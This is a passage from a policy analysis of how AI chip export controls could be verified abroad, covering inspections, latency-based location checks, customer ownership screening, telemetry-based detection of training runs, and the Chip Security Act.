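American companies have been more cautious. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Epoch AI still listed OpenAI as the user in November. The lease matters for export controls because turning away Chinese customers now costs G42 almost nothing, but it would mean giving up needed revenue if American tenants stay away and G42 has expensive buildings to fill.

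## How a host can show where chips are and who uses them

G42 or a landlord in Johor can promise Washington that it will refuse Chinese tenants, but the promise is worth little unless an outsider can check it. The outsider has to find out whether the chips are still there, who is using them, and for what. Evidence on one of these points does little to settle the others. For example, a server can be in the building named on its export papers while it is used to train a model for a company in Shenzhen.

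### Counting chips on site

An end-use check is a visit by American officials to a foreign buyer to confirm what became of exported goods. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment, when BIS could still have stopped the goods. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks.

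BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). That works out at almost 150 checks per officer a year, on goods of every kind. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects four times a year would take 468 checks, a quarter of the world total. The legal publisher Mondaq reported that the 2027 budget request would raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. The figures of 11 and 25 may differ because BIS has added posts since July 2025 or because the two sources count different staff.

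Staff of another Commerce Department agency do some of the remaining checks. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in a review of firearms exports that without guidance for these staff, BIS could not be sure they were qualified or impartial.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that an inspection start with the data centre handing over its licence, a map of its racks and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors would then compare a random sample with BIS's records and check that the machines run. BIS's records are weak for this purpose because they show what a company has received over the years, not what it should have on site today.

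The sample can be small. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of 59 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95 per cent.

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300, almost regardless of the data centre's size. The inspector has to draw the sample from the seller's delivery records, because an operator that has sold some chips will leave them off its own list. Even a clean result is not conclusive, because companies have deceived inspectors before, including, allegedly, in the Supermicro case.

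An auditor who cannot travel can direct a live video tour, telling staff which rack to open and asking them to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this below a visit because AI can now generate convincing live video. They give a higher rating to a scheme in which BIS would pick a chip at random by serial number and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to an American embassy. An owner who had sold the chip to a buyer in Shenzhen would have to get it removed from a working server and smuggled back in that time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s. In the newest systems, though, several chips share a board, so handing over one would put others out of service.

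### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification uses a timing measurement instead of a visit. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. A reference server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server records how long this took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance. A computer without the key can only forward the number to the chip and wait for the reply.

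Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel there and back, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server receives a chip's reply within 2 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is within 200 km of the server. If the chip were 2,500 km away, roughly the distance from Johor to Shenzhen, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

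The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because cables do not run straight, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If a chip across the street takes 5 milliseconds to answer, the reply shows only that it is within 500 km. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, provided that nobody has extracted its key or taken over the server, but a slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved.

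Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private links could make a distant chip seem closer. A system calibrated to ordinary internet delays might then underestimate the distance, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers 300 km per millisecond. Even at that speed, a round trip to a chip 2,500 km away takes almost 17 milliseconds.

The number of servers needed depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest part of China with room for large data centres, is about 1,900 km from Johor, so no reply from there can arrive in under 12 milliseconds. Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Johor, and chips there should normally answer faster than that. One server in Johor could rule out China for most of Malaysia's data centres, and a second or third would guard against breakdowns and tampering. Hanoi is much harder because it is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. The limit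 there would be about 1 millisecond, and the chip could take that long just to sign its reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) singles out such border areas as needing unusually high accuracy.

Locating a chip, rather than just ruling out one country, requires measuring its distance from at least three servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' software. If we assume that a secure server costs $50,000 a year, the annual budget would pay for 50 to 250 servers.

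The method cannot track chips that are switched off, and a front company may never switch its servers on before sending them to China. A missing response therefore has to count as a warning. Sellers could register every chip at a declared site, and each chip would have to respond from there within 60 days of delivery. This rule would have flagged the buyer in the Supermicro case within months, because the buyer allegedly had no room to install its servers. The register would also have shown which of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were running at sites the company had declared.

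### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers part of such a system. Its Fleet Intelligence service, announced in December 2025 and now generally available, collects readings from a customer's GPUs and uses cryptography to check their integrity. TechSpot reported that the dashboard also shows where the GPUs are. But according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide, the cryptographic check works only on Blackwell and newer chips, so H100s and H200s run without it. Researchers have built a rudimentary delay-based prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has said it is developing its own version, which will reportedly come to Blackwell chips first.

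The larger weakness is that customers choose whether to install the software, and a smuggler will not install it. The location data can help with enforcement only if a seller, lender or host government makes installation a condition of getting chips.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text would give Commerce a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's own attestation or a location signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Commerce would choose among these, so the act could become law without any chip reporting its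 location. The text also seems to exclude chips already installed abroad, unless someone moves them.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act's text allows "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move equipment beforehand. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also finds the one-year deadline far too long. Commerce could meet both objections without changing the text by acting early and making its audits unannounced.

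In early December 2026, the act was still being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers want to add to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Identifying the customer

A 2-millisecond response may show that a chip is in Johor, but its user could still be Alibaba. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers and data centres are expected to find out who owns their customers. They usually do this by screening names. The company collects the names of the customer, its directors and its shareholders, and software compares them with the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists.

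Simply checking customers against lists can miss subsidiaries, because a new company in Singapore with a local director will not be on any list. Avellar and Grunewald recommend tracing the holding companies behind it with commercial platforms that assemble ownership chains from corporate filings. Where a register of owners is secret or out of date, these platforms can add little to what the customer declared.

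Avellar and Grunewald treat identity checks as useful for screening buyers before a sale but not for monitoring them afterwards. That is less true of rentals, because the host deals with its customer every month and can see which bank account pays the bill, who holds the log-ins and where those people connect from. Engineers can hide their location, but a customer that uses thousands of chips for a year also needs technical support and has to move a lot of data, which may give the host other evidence of who is using the chips.

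Identity checks by a single cloud company also miss customers that split their rentals among several providers to stay below the licensing threshold. To catch them, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Competitors will not want to show one another their customer lists, so an auditor or a government office would probably have to hold the records and tell each company only whether a customer's total had passed the threshold.

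### Inferring what the chips are doing

A landlord can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's data. Its billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, from which it can estimate the total computing:

operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips.

For 4,000 H100s that run for 30 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, this gives

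989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million × 4,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is 2.9 million chip-hours, about as many as DeepSeek V3's final training run took. No ordinary company website needs so much.

The pattern of activity also helps distinguish training from answering users. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, whereas the load on a service that answers users rises and falls with the time of day. The difference is visible even on a single chip. Training involves processing some data, calculating how each of the model's parameters contributed to the error, and then updating the parameters. Answering a question requires only the first step, so it uses less energy and lacks the distinctive drop in power during the update.

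Two studies tested how well software can recognise these signs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covered 162 different jobs on nine types of GPU, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200, recording five seconds at a time.

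| Test | Question | Overall accuracy | Detection of the best-disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training or not? | 98.2% | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, answering users, or non-AI work? | 97% | 48–88%; at least 98% with an extra rule |

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari found that their software caught 98.9 per cent of training runs but also flagged 3.06 per cent of other jobs. If a data centre ran 1,000 jobs and 10 were hidden training, the software would flag nearly all 10, along with about 30 other jobs. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the tenant for an explanation, but cannot justify a penalty by itself.

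The methods of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a tenant using them would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time. Renting the extra chips would cost more and could push the tenant over the licensing threshold.

Both tests were small compared with a commercial cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. A single meter for a whole site would be far more practical than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for such a meter to pick out the rhythm of one large training run among many smaller jobs, but its power traces come from a mathematical model, not a working data centre.

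Detecting training does not reveal what the model is for. Neither test tried to tell a language model from a recommender system, though that distinction decides whether a large Chinese tenant is exempt from the November rule. Some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons research, may also need too little computing to be noticed. The boundary between training and use may fade too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models now do more of their work while answering, so a rule that covers only training will miss a growing share of what matters.

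### Who could run the checks

| Checker | What it is best placed to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Location, through the chip's key and serial number | Loses sales if it finds violations |
| Data-centre operator | Tenants' identity and computing use | Earns rent from the tenants it would report |
| Host government | Company records, customs records, unannounced visits | Few trained staff; wants the investment |
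| US government | Licences, sales records, intelligence on owners | Few officers; needs the host's consent to enter |

The operator has the best information about users and purpose and the strongest motive to conceal it, so it matters who controls the monitoring instruments. A landlord monitoring a tenant can trust the readings from its own chips because the tenant does not control the hardware. But the landlord could give a regulator false readings, so the regulator would need tamper-proof chips or its own probe on site.

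Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the routine work to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. This would reduce the workload of BIS's few officers, but an auditor whom the data centre chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a few of their inspections. Hosts could use the same firms. G42 is developing its own framework to show how customers use its computing power.

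### Objections

Cost is a weak objection to location verification. The servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year, about 8 per cent of the $151.9 million that BIS requested for new agents and officers abroad. Inspections and ownership research cost much more per site, so it makes sense to reserve them for large buyers and for chips that do not respond to location checks.

The semiconductor industry has questioned whether tracking works. Its American trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's product is better evidence that the basic functions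 are feasible, though it doesn't show that they would withstand a determined smuggler. Trade groups also want proof at global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, calls this a catch-22 because only deployment could supply that proof. A trial in Malaysia and Singapore would be a reasonable way to resolve this.

Checking what a chip is used for raises more serious privacy concerns than checking where it is. A reply to a reference server reveals only a chip's identity and rough location. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no code or customer data, but they show when a customer is training, which a competitor would like to know. Detailed power measurements can reveal more, and other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct parts of AI models. A regulator could reduce this risk by using a much slower probe and keeping only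 the detector's conclusion, since Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with one reading in 256.

Some installations cannot connect to an outside server for security reasons, so the act allows on-site audits instead. These audits would also suit a host's own military or intelligence sites, if the host were willing to admit auditors.

Host governments may object most strongly to a foreign power monitoring equipment on their territory. Sharing the instruments could partly address this objection. Malaysia could run one reference server in Johor while BIS ran another in Singapore, and each could compare its results with the other's. Malaysia could also inspect tenants' ownership under its own law and pass on only the cases that exceed the American threshold. China might still retaliate, because Beijing would know who had supplied the names.

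Sharing works less well if the chips can also be switched off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft of the Chip Security Act avoided mandatory kill switches and left more intrusive mechanisms for later study. But Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. That would give Washington power over chips already delivered. A host would need American permission to keep its data centres running, which would give it a strong reason to buy Chinese chips as soon as they are good enough.
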